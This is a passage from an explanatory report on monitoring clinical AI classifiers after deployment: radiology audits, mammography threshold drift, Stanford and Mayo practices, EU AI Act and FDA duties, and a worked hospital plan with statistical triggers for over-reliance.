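The images and outputs at site 2 might also have helped explain the trend. If the tools had reported fewer findings per image in the later sessions, readers would have found it easier to accept whole outputs, and agreement would have risen without any change in their behaviour. The monitor's data can't be used to check this, because the platform kept the raw data behind the image and output monitors for only 30 days. The researchers extracted site 2's data after that period, so the site has results only from the reader monitor.

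Luis and colleagues call the loss an important operational finding and recommend longer retention, automatic extraction, or keeping the results as part of the hospital's clinical risk records. Thirty days is too short for almost every case discussed so far, because many reference labels take at least that long to arrive. Researchers could measure Allegheny's scoring fault only because they had stored data from which to recalculate the scores. A hospital should keep monitoring data at least until the slowest reference label has arrived and reviewers have had time to use it.

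Storage needs are small because the 112 numbers for each X-ray (27 image positions and 85 findings) take up less than a kilobyte, so 100,000 X-rays would need under 100 megabytes. The hospital should also keep the tool's version, the limits in force, and each reader's decision and when it was made. Since these records concern patients and staff, the hospital will need to decide before launch who may see them and when to delete them.

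The study does not show how well the monitor would detect a real fault. The researchers did not introduce one, for example by blurring some images or altering a tool's threshold halfway through, so the quiet charts at site 1 could mean that nothing changed or that the charts were too insensitive. They also did not test any corrective action, and they left validating the escalation thresholds to future work.

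The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025) reports that participants in a workshop on FAMOS proposed a lower threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention, and mentioned a 5% deviation as a possible reason to investigate. Such thresholds need testing. If a reader normally accepts 70% of outputs, chance alone would move that rate by more than five percentage points in 61% of sessions of 18 images. Measuring the rate to within five points would take about 18 such sessions. Participants were also unsure who should act on an alert, which hospital escalation rules have to specify.

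## Hospital radiology: from a changed reading to a decision

UK radiology departments now have national advice on who should act when a reading changes. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) recommends that each department make one person responsible for monitoring its AI tools and reporting regularly to the clinical director. It leaves audit frequency, sample sizes and thresholds to local governance meetings.

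### People, process and product

The College wants departments to monitor whether all users work with the AI as intended ("people"), whether the AI receives all the relevant images and returns results promptly ("process"), and whether it detects findings accurately ("product").

In a hypothetical case from the guidance, a tool moved abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list. It was not approved for children, so it did not move up the scan of a child with a brain haemorrhage. The radiographer saw the abnormality but assumed the tool would flag it, and the report came several hours late. The department kept the tool for adults and changed the list so that every child's head scan went to the top. Measuring the tool's accuracy on adult scans would not have exposed this problem.

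### Auditing a pneumothorax tool

For the product, the College gives an example audit of a tool that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. It starts in shadow mode. Auditors compare the AI's findings with the radiologists' reports, either by hand or with software that searches the reports for the word, and an expert radiologist ideally settles the disagreements. The department can then calculate the enhanced detection rate:

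enhanced detection rate = pneumothoraces that the report missed and the AI found / all confirmed pneumothoraces

Suppose the audit confirms 200 pneumothoraces. The radiologists and the AI both found 160, the radiologists alone found 28, and the AI alone found 12. The enhanced detection rate is 12/200, or 6%. The AI's sensitivity is 86% and the radiologists' is 94%.

The expert's review has to come before these calculations. The guidance defines a false positive as an AI flag that the report does not confirm, so without the review, the AI's 12 extra finds would count as errors. If the AI also raised 40 truly false flags, its positive predictive value would appear as 75% instead of 81%. The College also offers a simpler audit that checks only the X-rays the AI flagged, so it cannot find the 28 cases the AI missed.

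Once the tool is live, the department repeats the audit and also checks what emergency doctors wrote before the radiology report arrived. This second phase matters because the enhanced detection rate measures only the possible benefit, since a radiologist who sees the AI's flag may still reject it.

### A rise in disagreement from 3% to 8%

The College's example of a trigger is a rise in AI–human disagreement on pneumothorax cases from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audit cycles. The guidance gives no sample size and doesn't make clear whether one cycle at 8% is enough. The table shows the chance of an alarm under both interpretations, assuming cases are independent. It also includes two lower limits.

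| Cases per cycle | Disagreements needed | One cycle, true rate 3% | One cycle, true rate 8% | Two in a row, true rate 3% | Two in a row, true rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 (8%) | 17% | 61% | 3% | 37% |
| 100 | 8 (8%) | 1% | 55% | 0.01% | 31% |
| 200 | 16 (8%) | 0.04% | 54% | practically 0 | 29% |
| 100 | 6 (6%) | 8% | 82% | 0.7% | 67% |
| 200 | 11 (5.5%) | 4% | 93% | 0.2% | 87% |

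With 25 cases, two disagreements are enough for an alarm, and chance alone will produce them in about one cycle in six. A larger sample makes false alarms rare but does not improve detection, because a sample from a department with a true rate of 8% will reach 8% only about half the time. Requiring an alarm in two cycles in a row makes detection even less likely. To detect a rise to 8% reliably, the department has to set its limit well below 8% and audit enough cases to keep false alarms rare.

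These figures also assume that the department knows its normal rate is 3%. If that rate comes from a single cycle of 100 cases with three disagreements, and the next 100 cases have eight, the evidence of a change is weak. If 11 disagreements were spread at random over two equal cycles, the split would be at least this uneven about 21% of the time.

The Royal College of Radiologists suggests responding to an alarm with extra sampling, closer monitoring or temporary suspension pending review. In the pneumothorax example, the department would review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understood the cause.

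Additional sampling works well as a second stage. Suppose the department audits 100 cases per cycle. If it finds six or more disagreements, it audits another 200 cases, and if at least 11 of those disagree, it suspends the tool. The chance of suspension per cycle is about 0.3% if the true disagreement rate is 3%, and about 76% if it is 8%. While nothing is wrong, the department audits an average of only 116 cases per cycle. Needless suspensions are worth avoiding because they can harm patients too. In the shadow-mode example, suspending the tool could lead to up to six more missed cases for every 100 pneumothoraces.

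The department cannot determine from statistics alone what went wrong. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals have staff from several disciplines reconstruct individual AI errors and near misses in a structured, blameless review. For the pneumothorax tool, the reviewers could establish whether the AI's findings had changed or the radiologists had started to reject correct ones.

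### When the radiologist has seen the output

In shadow mode, the radiologist writes the report without seeing the AI's output, so the report is an independent check on the AI. The report may contain mistakes, but the AI did not cause them. Once the radiologist sees the AI's output before writing, the output can influence the report that the auditor uses to score the AI.

Suppose the pneumothorax tool goes live and another 200 patients arrive with the same mix of cases. The radiologists accept ten of the 12 extra cases the AI finds. But when the AI misses a pneumothorax, the absence of a flag reassures them, as seems to have happened in the Nottingham mammography pilot, so they overlook half of the 28 cases they would have found alone.

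| | Shadow mode | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the pneumothorax | 160 | 170 |
| Only the AI finds it | 12 | 2 |
| Only the radiologist finds it | 28 | 14 |
| Neither finds it | 0 | 14 |
| Found by radiologists | 188 | 184 |
| Disagreements | 40 | 16 |
| AI's sensitivity according to the audit | 86% | 92% |
| AI's true sensitivity | 86% | 86% |

The AI performs as before and the radiologists find four fewer pneumothoraces, yet both of the audit's main readings improve. An expert who settles only the disagreements never sees the 14 cases that everyone missed, so this review does not correct the error. The rising agreement in the FAMOS study could hide the same problem.

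The College advises that a department looking only for change over time may not need full expert review, as long as it uses the same method throughout. This advice fails when the department compares shadow mode with live use, even though the method stays the same, because radiologists wrote the first set of reports without the AI and the second set with it. It can also fail later if radiologists come to rely on the AI more.

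A better label comes from a source the AI has not influenced. The College prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome where they exist. A second radiologist can also read a random sample without seeing the AI's output or the first report. The sample has to include X-rays that the AI and the first reader both called normal, so checking for a rare finding takes many readings. If the 14 missed cases lie among 10,000 such X-rays, a random sample of 500 will contain fewer than one on average. Searching later records for patients treated for a pneumothorax within a few days would find more of them with less work, but would miss mild cases that healed unnoticed.

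### A mammography software upgrade

The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where the mammography machines received a routine software upgrade. The AI's recall rate, the share of women it would call back for further tests, tripled to nearly 50%. The rate returned to what clinicians expected after the AI's threshold was recalibrated.

The original study's findings are less dramatic than the College's summary, which merges two of them. The study was a retrospective analysis of 55,916 screening visits in the Grampian region of Scotland between 2016 and 2019, so the AI did not affect any patient's care. With the manufacturer's preset threshold, the AI would have recalled 47.7% of the women over the whole period, both before and after the upgrade. The researchers then obtained a threshold suited to the site, with which the monthly recall rate would have been between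 8% and 13% on the old machine software and between 24% and 39% on the new one. The upgrade roughly tripled the rate, but from a much lower starting point.

The researchers first noticed that the recall rate had changed suddenly on four machines, on a different date for each. They checked the information stored with the images and found that the changes coincided with the software upgrades. The AI had not changed. The human first readers recalled about as many women as before, so a change in the patients was an unlikely cause.

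The AI's manufacturer then supplied separate thresholds for the two software versions. On images the manufacturer had not used for calibration, the AI's recall rate was 13.0%, compared with 48.3% under the preset threshold. The AI would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found by screening, 21 fewer than under the preset threshold. The first readers found 261, with a recall rate of 5.4%. The College's remark that the AI's rate now met clinical expectations is generous, since the UK standard for the complete screening process, with two readers and arbitration, is below 9%.

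A hospital could have detected this change quickly, without reference labels. If a machine's normal recall rate is 11%, the first 100 mammograms after the upgrade would produce around 30 flags instead of 11. The department would have to count flags separately for each machine, because if one of four equally busy machines had the new software, the overall rate would rise only to about 16%.

Resetting the threshold takes longer. The researchers gave the company 16,204 screening records to set it, but these included too few cancers from after the upgrade, so they supplied another 35. At about eight cancers per 1,000 visits, this service would take nearly three months to find 35. A department in this position should stop using the AI on the upgraded machines and rely on human readers until it has a tested threshold.

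Two recent studies suggest that the problem is common in mammography. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and found a shift that required a new threshold. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices. The AI's performance varied considerably between devices, and the researchers worked out a separate threshold for each. The data included only 130 cancers, so each threshold is based on a small number of them.

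Updates to the AI can be just as disruptive. In another of the College's cases, a department ran the old and new versions of a lung-nodule tool on the same scans. The two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. Using the same scans rules out a change in patients or scanners as the cause, but an expert still has to determine which version is right.

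### Stanford's plans and Mayo's checks

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital system, connects its measurements to decisions. Each monitoring plan specifies the metrics, when someone will review them, who must act if they change, and what that person should do. The plans cover whether the system runs properly, whether its output is accurate, and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

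The only accounts of individual plans available here are second-hand and come from commercial websites. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* reports that a model for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries usually in the legs, missed some of its targets for clinical follow-up. Stanford changed the workflow, and more patients then received the appropriate tests. If this account is right, Stanford changed what staff did with the model's output but not the model itself. Censinet, a software vendor, reports that Stanford also tracks how often staff accept or override alerts from a tool that predicts low-value laboratory tests.

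A plan for the mammography AI could use Stanford's four headings as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric | Flags in the latest 100 mammograms from each machine (normally 11) |
| Review date | Every Monday, and after the first 100 mammograms following any upgrade |
| Responsible person | The lead radiologist for breast screening |
| Follow-up action | At 20 flags or more, stop using the AI on that machine, check for software changes and have an expert review the flagged images |

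If the true rate stays at 11%, a sample of 100 has about a 0.6% chance of reaching 20 flags. With four machines and weekly checks, that means roughly one false alarm a year. If the rate rises to 30%, the first full sample after the change has a 99% chance of raising the alarm.

Mayo Clinic's programme has produced a more detailed record of what happened after alarms. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 algorithms developed in-house at Mayo, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs or process images, so they are not strictly classifiers, but the same faults in image delivery could affect a classifier.

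Every day, software sends alerts about technical failures, and staff can report errors. Every week, the team uses control charts and tests such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov to check the number of runs and failures, and any shifts in the images or patients. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm with feedback from its users.

| Signal at Mayo | Cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly runs of a brain-imaging algorithm fell to zero | Someone had changed the description attached to the scans | Run it manually, then correct the routing rules |
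| Weekly runs of a prostate algorithm fell to zero | A change in technical architecture blocked the scans | Retire it, because another model was available |
| User responses to a body-composition algorithm rose sharply | A new user was responding to the wrong algorithm's results | Explain the procedure and improve the training material |
| An artery algorithm often failed on scans from new CT scanners | The images were too large or the slices too thin | Exclude such scans and develop a new model |

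Only the annual review revealed the pattern in the artery algorithm's failures. Staff had reported them one by one, and each seemed different until the team compared a year's cases. The monthly failure rate had risen through much of 2024, while its running average stayed below 5%. Specialists had their images ready in a median of 19 minutes when the algorithm worked and 44 minutes when they had to start from scratch. Some large scans ran for over an hour before failing, so excluding them saved time even before the new model was ready.

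In the College's terms, these were mostly process failures. Radiologists can accept, correct or reject the output of four of the algorithms, but Cook and colleagues use those responses mainly to measure how much people use the tools. They do not report how often radiologists accepted wrong output. A hospital that wants to know whether its AI is running could therefore follow Mayo's checks, but it would need additional measures for over-reliance.

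### How much monitoring hospitals do, and who pays

Few of the 16 radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had anything comparable. Ten were not monitoring AI at all, mostly because their projects were still in early evaluation, and only one described using software to extract diagnoses from reports for comparison with the AI. The researchers had chosen people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments may have been doing less. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) concluded that most radiology AI in use still lacked robust performance monitoring. It proposes using a group of additional models to signal when a tool's finding, such as a brain bleed, is uncertain.

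Some departments add a button for radiologists to record whether they agree with the AI. One interviewee objected that people do not always click it, and click more often for errors than for normal results. This can inflate the measured disagreement rate. If radiologists record 60% of their disagreements but only 20% of their agreements, a true rate of 3% will appear as 8.5%, enough to set off the College's illustrative trigger.

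The interviewees' most common complaint was a lack of time and resources. One had done the work "voluntarily without getting paid". The Institute for Healthcare Improvement likewise says that most health systems have neither the staff nor the money for comprehensive monitoring. It describes organisations that share responsibility for each model between a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional, which covers the necessary skills but requires time from three people. The alternative is often an occasional check. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, one senior clinical informaticist recalled that the field had started by telling people to check a model at least once a year.

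Expert audits can use up much of the time the AI saves. Suppose a tool saves 30 seconds on each of 3,000 X-rays a month, which comes to 25 hours. If an expert needs five minutes per case, an audit of 200 cases takes about 17 hours. A monthly audit would use up two thirds of the time saved, and a quarterly audit 22%. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore recommends more frequent and thorough audits for high-risk uses and lighter checks for other uses. Counting flags or runs takes little time once the software exists, so a department can do that weekly and reserve the experts' time for alarms and scheduled audits.

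Hospitals can also pool their cases. Five hospitals with 40 pneumothorax cases each would have the 200 needed for the better trigger in the earlier table. They would also have to keep separate results for each site and software version, because a fault at one hospital might not show up in the pooled rate.

The College considers funding essential but does not say where it should come from. Manufacturers are legally required to monitor their products, while departments are responsible for local monitoring. Two of the radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues thought it fair for companies to compensate hospitals for performance data, perhaps through a discount or paid research time. Others did not want to leave monitoring to the companies, and one said vendors should not "mark their own homework". A hospital could avoid this conflict of interest by having the supplier pay for the audit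 and an independent radiologist provide the labels.

Purchase contracts should settle in advance who is responsible for recalibration after another supplier's upgrade, and who pays for it. In the Grampian case, the maker of the mammography machines had changed its software, but the AI company had to produce new thresholds and the screening service had to supply thousands of records.

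## What EU and US rules require after deployment

A purchase contract can settle who pays for recalibration, but some duties apply regardless of the contract. In the European Union, these duties come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices, and bank supervisors issue separate guidance for banks. Neither the Act nor the FDA sets a numerical threshold for when a classifier must be reviewed, and neither explicitly requires anyone to measure over-reliance.

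The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as assessing creditworthiness, and Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. The company that develops a system and puts it on the market is the provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. For a mammography tool, these are usually the software company and the hospital. A bank that builds its own credit model is both.

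### Human oversight and automation bias (Article 14)

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

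This duty concerns design, so a provider could argue that a warning on the screen and an override button satisfy it, even if clinicians then accept 80% of wrong outputs. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened a more general duty to train staff. Organisations must now only "support the development of AI literacy" and need not guarantee any particular level.

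### The deployer's and provider's monitoring duties (Articles 26 and 72)

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and suspend its use.

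The Act does not define how much evidence gives a deployer "reason to consider" this. If accepted errors rise from 5% to 14.5% of discharges, as in the opening example, a hospital would find it hard to deny that it has a reason. A rise from 5% to 6% is debatable. The Act also refers to the instructions, so if these tell doctors to check every output and the doctors stop, the hospital may decide that it has a staffing problem and need not suspend the tool.

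*Article 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime and evaluate whether it still meets the requirements for such systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

Those requirements include Article 14, on human oversight. A provider therefore arguably has to check whether that oversight still works, which is difficult without knowing how often people accept wrong outputs. This is the best basis in the Act for requiring providers to measure reliance, but it depends on interpretation.

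The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus removed that power in July 2026 and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Monitoring plans remain compulsory, but a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes the new template as voluntary and cites flexibility for providers as a reason for the change.

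### Serious incidents (Article 73)

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. A serious incident is one in which the system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. For medical devices,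 reports under the AI Act cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries.

These rules suit a sudden failure better than a gradual decline. If clinicians slowly accept more errors, each one may look like an ordinary misjudgement, and the increase shows only when someone calculates the rate.

### Where a signal can be lost

These four articles, together with the Act's rules on instructions and logs, only partly connect what the provider knows about its changes to the model with what the deployer knows about what happened to the patients or borrowers.

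| Information | Who usually has it | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions and test results | Provider | Declare accuracy in the instructions |
| Automatic logs of use | Whoever controls them | Keep them for at least six months |
| Later outcomes | Deployer | Inform the provider "where relevant" |
| Overrides and first judgements | Deployer, if anyone records them | Inform the provider "where relevant" |
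| Upgrades to connected equipment | Equipment supplier or deployer | No specific duty to tell the AI provider |

Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers". If a provider's instructions never mention overrides, the hospital has little reason to record them and the provider may never see them. The provider should therefore state in the instructions which figures it needs and how often it needs them.

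A signal can also be too weak for any one deployer to notice. Suppose ten hospitals each have 200 discharges a month, and accepted errors rise from 10 to 13 a month at each hospital. Chance would produce 13 or more at a given hospital in about 20% of months. A provider that received all ten counts would see the total rise from 100 to 130, and chance would produce a total that high in only about 0.2% of months.

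The law firm Taylor Wessing summarises the log-retention rule as requiring logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the intended use, and for at least six months. The minimum may be too short when outcomes take longer to arrive. A lender that kept logs for only six months could not check its old decisions against later repayment outcomes, so it could hardly call that period appropriate. Financial institutions must also follow their own sector's record-keeping rules.

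### When the duties start

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are finished (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance and voluntary monitoring template are due |
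| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 start to apply to Annex III uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles start to apply to products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 apply. They are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, and the tracker Digital Policy Alert lists them as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until the later dates, so it is doubtful that providers have anything to report before then.

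Many systems already in use may stay outside the high-risk rules. A system launched before the relevant date will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards or if it is intended for use by public authorities. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a private clinic could buy a tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027, and its provider would have no monitoring duty under the Act. Medical device law would still apply.

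The exemption may also discourage repairs, because a bank whose exempt credit model has drifted might put off a redesign that would make the model subject to the full set of duties. The Omnibus does not specify whether recalibration is a significant change in design. The Act already partly answers a similar question for systems that continue to learn. Changes to these systems that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

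### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

The FDA has developed the same idea further. A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs a new marketing submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final guidance, August 2025) explains how to get future changes approved in advance. A plan describes the changes, sets out how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and assesses their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make each described change without another submission.

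Suitable changes include retraining a model on new data to improve its accuracy, or adapting it to images from another scanner. The device must keep its intended use, so a company could not use a plan to turn a pneumothorax detector into a test for lung cancer. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers when a modification still triggers a new submission.

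A performance trigger can form part of the method. A manufacturer that wanted to prepare for an upgrade like the one in Grampian could write a plan along these lines, with illustrative numbers:

1. **Change.** Set a new threshold for images from an upgraded mammography machine, with the same intended use.
2. **Method.** If the AI flags at least 20 of 100 mammograms from one machine, stop using it there and set a new threshold. Test this on images with 35 confirmed cancers that played no part in setting it. Release the threshold if the AI flags at least 30 of the cancers and its recall rate is at most 15%.
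3. **Impact.** Compare the risks of missed cancers and needless recalls with those of keeping the old threshold or leaving the AI off, and explain how the tests limit them.

If the new threshold finds 91% of cancers, as in the Scottish study, it has a 92% chance of passing the cancer test. But a threshold that finds only 80% would still pass 27% of the time, so the manufacturer should include more cancers in the test if it can get them. If the new threshold fails, the AI stays off on that machine. The manufacturer can then try again within the plan or propose a different remedy to the FDA.

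The plan concerns changes to the device, so it would not help much if staff started accepting more errors from an unchanged model. It also depends on hospitals sending the flag counts to the manufacturer. The guidance only makes recommendations. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard statement that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

Separate federal rules do require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, normally within 30 days. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. Like reports under Article 73, these have the weakness that they begin with an individual injury.

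### The FDA's 2025 request for comment

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how organisations measure AI-enabled devices in real use. It said that many devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how they will behave as conditions change. It was particularly interested in methods already used at scale in clinical settings.

Among other things, the agency asked what triggers a more intensive evaluation and how organisations define and respond to a decline in performance. It also asked how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance over time, and which designs, training or communication keep that use safe. The agency proposed no answers and stated that the request was neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

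The FDA has not yet set requirements on these questions. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to finalise its guidance on marketing submissions and lifecycle management for AI-enabled devices in the 2027 fiscal year. The draft dates from January 2025, before the request.

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA also asked about monitoring, but for generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. If the FDA did the same for classifiers, weak triggers would become more dangerous, because monitoring would have to catch problems that tests before approval now catch. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments,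 with widely differing advice.

### Should the law set the thresholds?

One reason to leave review triggers to local judgement is statistical. If a law required a review whenever a model's monthly error rate reached 15%, and the normal rate was 10%, a clinic with 100 cases a month would have a 7% chance of a false alarm each month, or about 60% over a year. A hospital with 2,000 cases a month would almost never have a false alarm, but its error rate could rise to 14% and harm dozens of patients without the law requiring a review.

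Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A needless follow-up appointment takes an hour of someone's time, while a missed cancer can be fatal, so one service may tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable in another. A legal limit can also become a target, so managers of a hospital that has to act at 15% may treat 14% as good enough. The Royal College of Radiologists and the US bank supervisors likewise let the organisations that use the models set the limits.

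Local judgement helps only if someone exercises it, and most of the radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed were not monitoring AI at all. Providers and hospitals that set limits often have a reason to make them lax, since the provider wants to keep selling the tool and the hospital wants to keep using it. A plan with a limit of 40% might look complete but never trigger a review. Authorities have little basis for challenging such a plan when the rules use words such as "proportionate", and patients cannot compare hospitals that use different limits.

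The case for letting organisations set their own numerical limits is convincing, but it does not justify letting them operate without any. A law could require each deployer to write down a limit before launch, along with its false-alarm rate and its chance of detecting a stated decline. An authority could then check whether each limit was adequate, even though limits would differ between deployers.

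It could, for example, require an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of accepted errors within three months. A hospital with 200 discharges a month and a normal accepted-error rate of 5% expects 30 accepted errors in that time. A limit of 42 would give a false-alarm rate of about 2% per quarter and a 99% chance of detecting the doubling. A clinic with 20 discharges a month expects three accepted errors. A limit of seven would give a false-alarm rate of 3% but only a 39% chance of detecting the doubling. To reach 80%, small clinics would have to pool their results or accept more false alarms.

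Such a rule would also make deployers measure reliance, which is its main benefit but also its main burden. The extra work is small for tools whose labels come from routine records, such as readmissions. For a radiology tool, measuring reliance may take hours of expert reading or a set of planted cases, so a regulator could reasonably start with uses where labels are easy to get or where the errors people accept do the most harm.

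## A worked monitoring plan with joint triggers

An organisation must work out a complete plan before it can state a limit's false-alarm rate and chance of detection. The plan below is for an invented classifier at an invented hospital, so the figures for both are illustrative. According to *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a monitoring plan written before deployment should identify baseline performance, data feeds, alert thresholds, review frequency, responsible people, escalation routes, corrective actions and criteria for withdrawing the system.

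### The hospital and its labels

The classifier runs whenever a ward nurse is worried that a patient is deteriorating, which happens 3,000 times a month. It marks the patient as "urgent" or "not urgent", and the nurse decides whether to call the critical-care outreach team. Of the 3,000 patients, 600 need that team. The classifier marks 660 patients as urgent, 180 of them wrongly, and marks 120 who need the team as not urgent. It is wrong in 300 cases, or 10%.

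Each month, software picks 300 cases at random. A senior clinician reads each record without seeing the model's output or the nurse's decision, and judges whether the patient needed urgent help when the model ran. This reference label describes the patient's condition at that moment, so a correct flag still counts as correct if treatment then succeeds. At ten minutes per case, labelling takes 50 hours a month.

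The hospital first ran the model in shadow mode for three months, during which nurses deciding alone were wrong in 12% of cases. Nurses don't see the model's outputs in shadow mode, so the hospital took its baselines for reliance from the first three months of live use. Nurses accepted 40% of wrong outputs and rejected 5% of right ones. Because the model was wrong in 10% of cases, accepted errors made up 4% of all cases and rejected correct outputs another 4.5%, so nurses using the model were wrong in 8.5% of cases.

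### A limit derived from harm

At a rate of 4%, nurses accept 120 errors a month. Suppose a review of past cases found that one accepted error in 60 led to serious avoidable harm, or two patients harmed a month. The hospital's board decides to tolerate at most one more patient harmed a month. That allows 60 more accepted errors, or 180 a month, so the tolerable accepted-error rate is 6%.

Because this rate is the product of model error and over-reliance, many combinations reach the limit:

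| Model error | Highest tolerable acceptance of wrong outputs |
|---|---|
| 6% | 100% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 12% | 50% |
| 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 30% |

The result is sensitive to the estimate of harm. If one in 30 accepted errors were serious, it would take only 30 more accepted errors to harm one more patient, and the limit would be 5%. Missed patients are also usually harmed more than patients flagged needlessly, so a hospital with enough data should set a separate limit for accepted misses.

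Dolin and colleagues distinguish testing whether a model's loss of performance since launch is tolerable from testing whether the model meets a minimum specification. The 6% limit is a specification, because it stays the same however good the model was at launch. A hospital needs both kinds of limit. If it installed a better model with an accepted-error rate of 2.4%, the rate could double without reaching 6%, and only a limit set relative to the new baseline would be likely to reveal the decline.

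Medical laboratories already use expected harm to decide how often to check their equipment. Until about a decade ago, they followed a rule of thumb, such as checking once a day or once a shift, according to *Analytical Sigma metrics*. *Practical application of Westgard Sigma rules with run size* describes a newer method, which limits the number of samples between checks so that an undetected fault is expected to produce at most one unreliable patient result. Under the scheme in *Risk-based redesign of internal quality control procedures for emergency immunoassays*, a laboratory measures two control samples per 1,000 patient samples for its most precise tests, and six per 45 for its least precise.

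The hospital can apply the same idea to serious harm. If the accepted-error rate rises from 4% to A, one additional patient is expected to suffer serious harm after 60/(A − 0.04) cases:

| New accepted-error rate | Cases until one more expected serious harm | Time at 100 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 8% | 1,500 | 15 days |
| 12% | 750 | 7–8 days |

A monthly check is adequate for a rise to 6% but much too slow for a rise to 12%, so the hospital also needs weekly signals that do not depend on labels, even though these signals are weaker evidence of harm.

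### Why the trigger uses the product

Separate limits on model error and on nurses' acceptance of wrong outputs can miss a rise in both. If the hospital set each limit by holding the other rate at its baseline, the limits would be 15% for model error and 60% for acceptance. Rates of 14% and 59% would cross neither limit, but nurses would accept errors in 8.3% of cases, or 248 a month.

Lower separate limits would close this gap but would cause many false alarms. Limits of 12% for model error and 50% for acceptance of wrong outputs keep the product of the two rates at or below 6%. However, in a month with 300 labels and no real change, model error would reach its limit by chance about 15% of the time, and acceptance would reach its limit by chance about 18% of the time.

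The joint trigger instead counts accepted errors directly. At 18 or more among the 300 labelled cases (6%), the hospital issues a warning and labels another 300 cases from the same month. If the second sample also contains at least 18, the hospital must act. Suppose a month produces these results:

| | First sample | Second sample | Limit if judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 39 of 300 (13%) | 40 of 300 (13%) | 15% |
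| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 of 39 (51%) | 21 of 40 (53%) | 60% |
| Accepted errors | 20 of 300 (6.7%) | 21 of 300 (7%) | 6% |

Neither part has reached its own limit, but the joint trigger fires.

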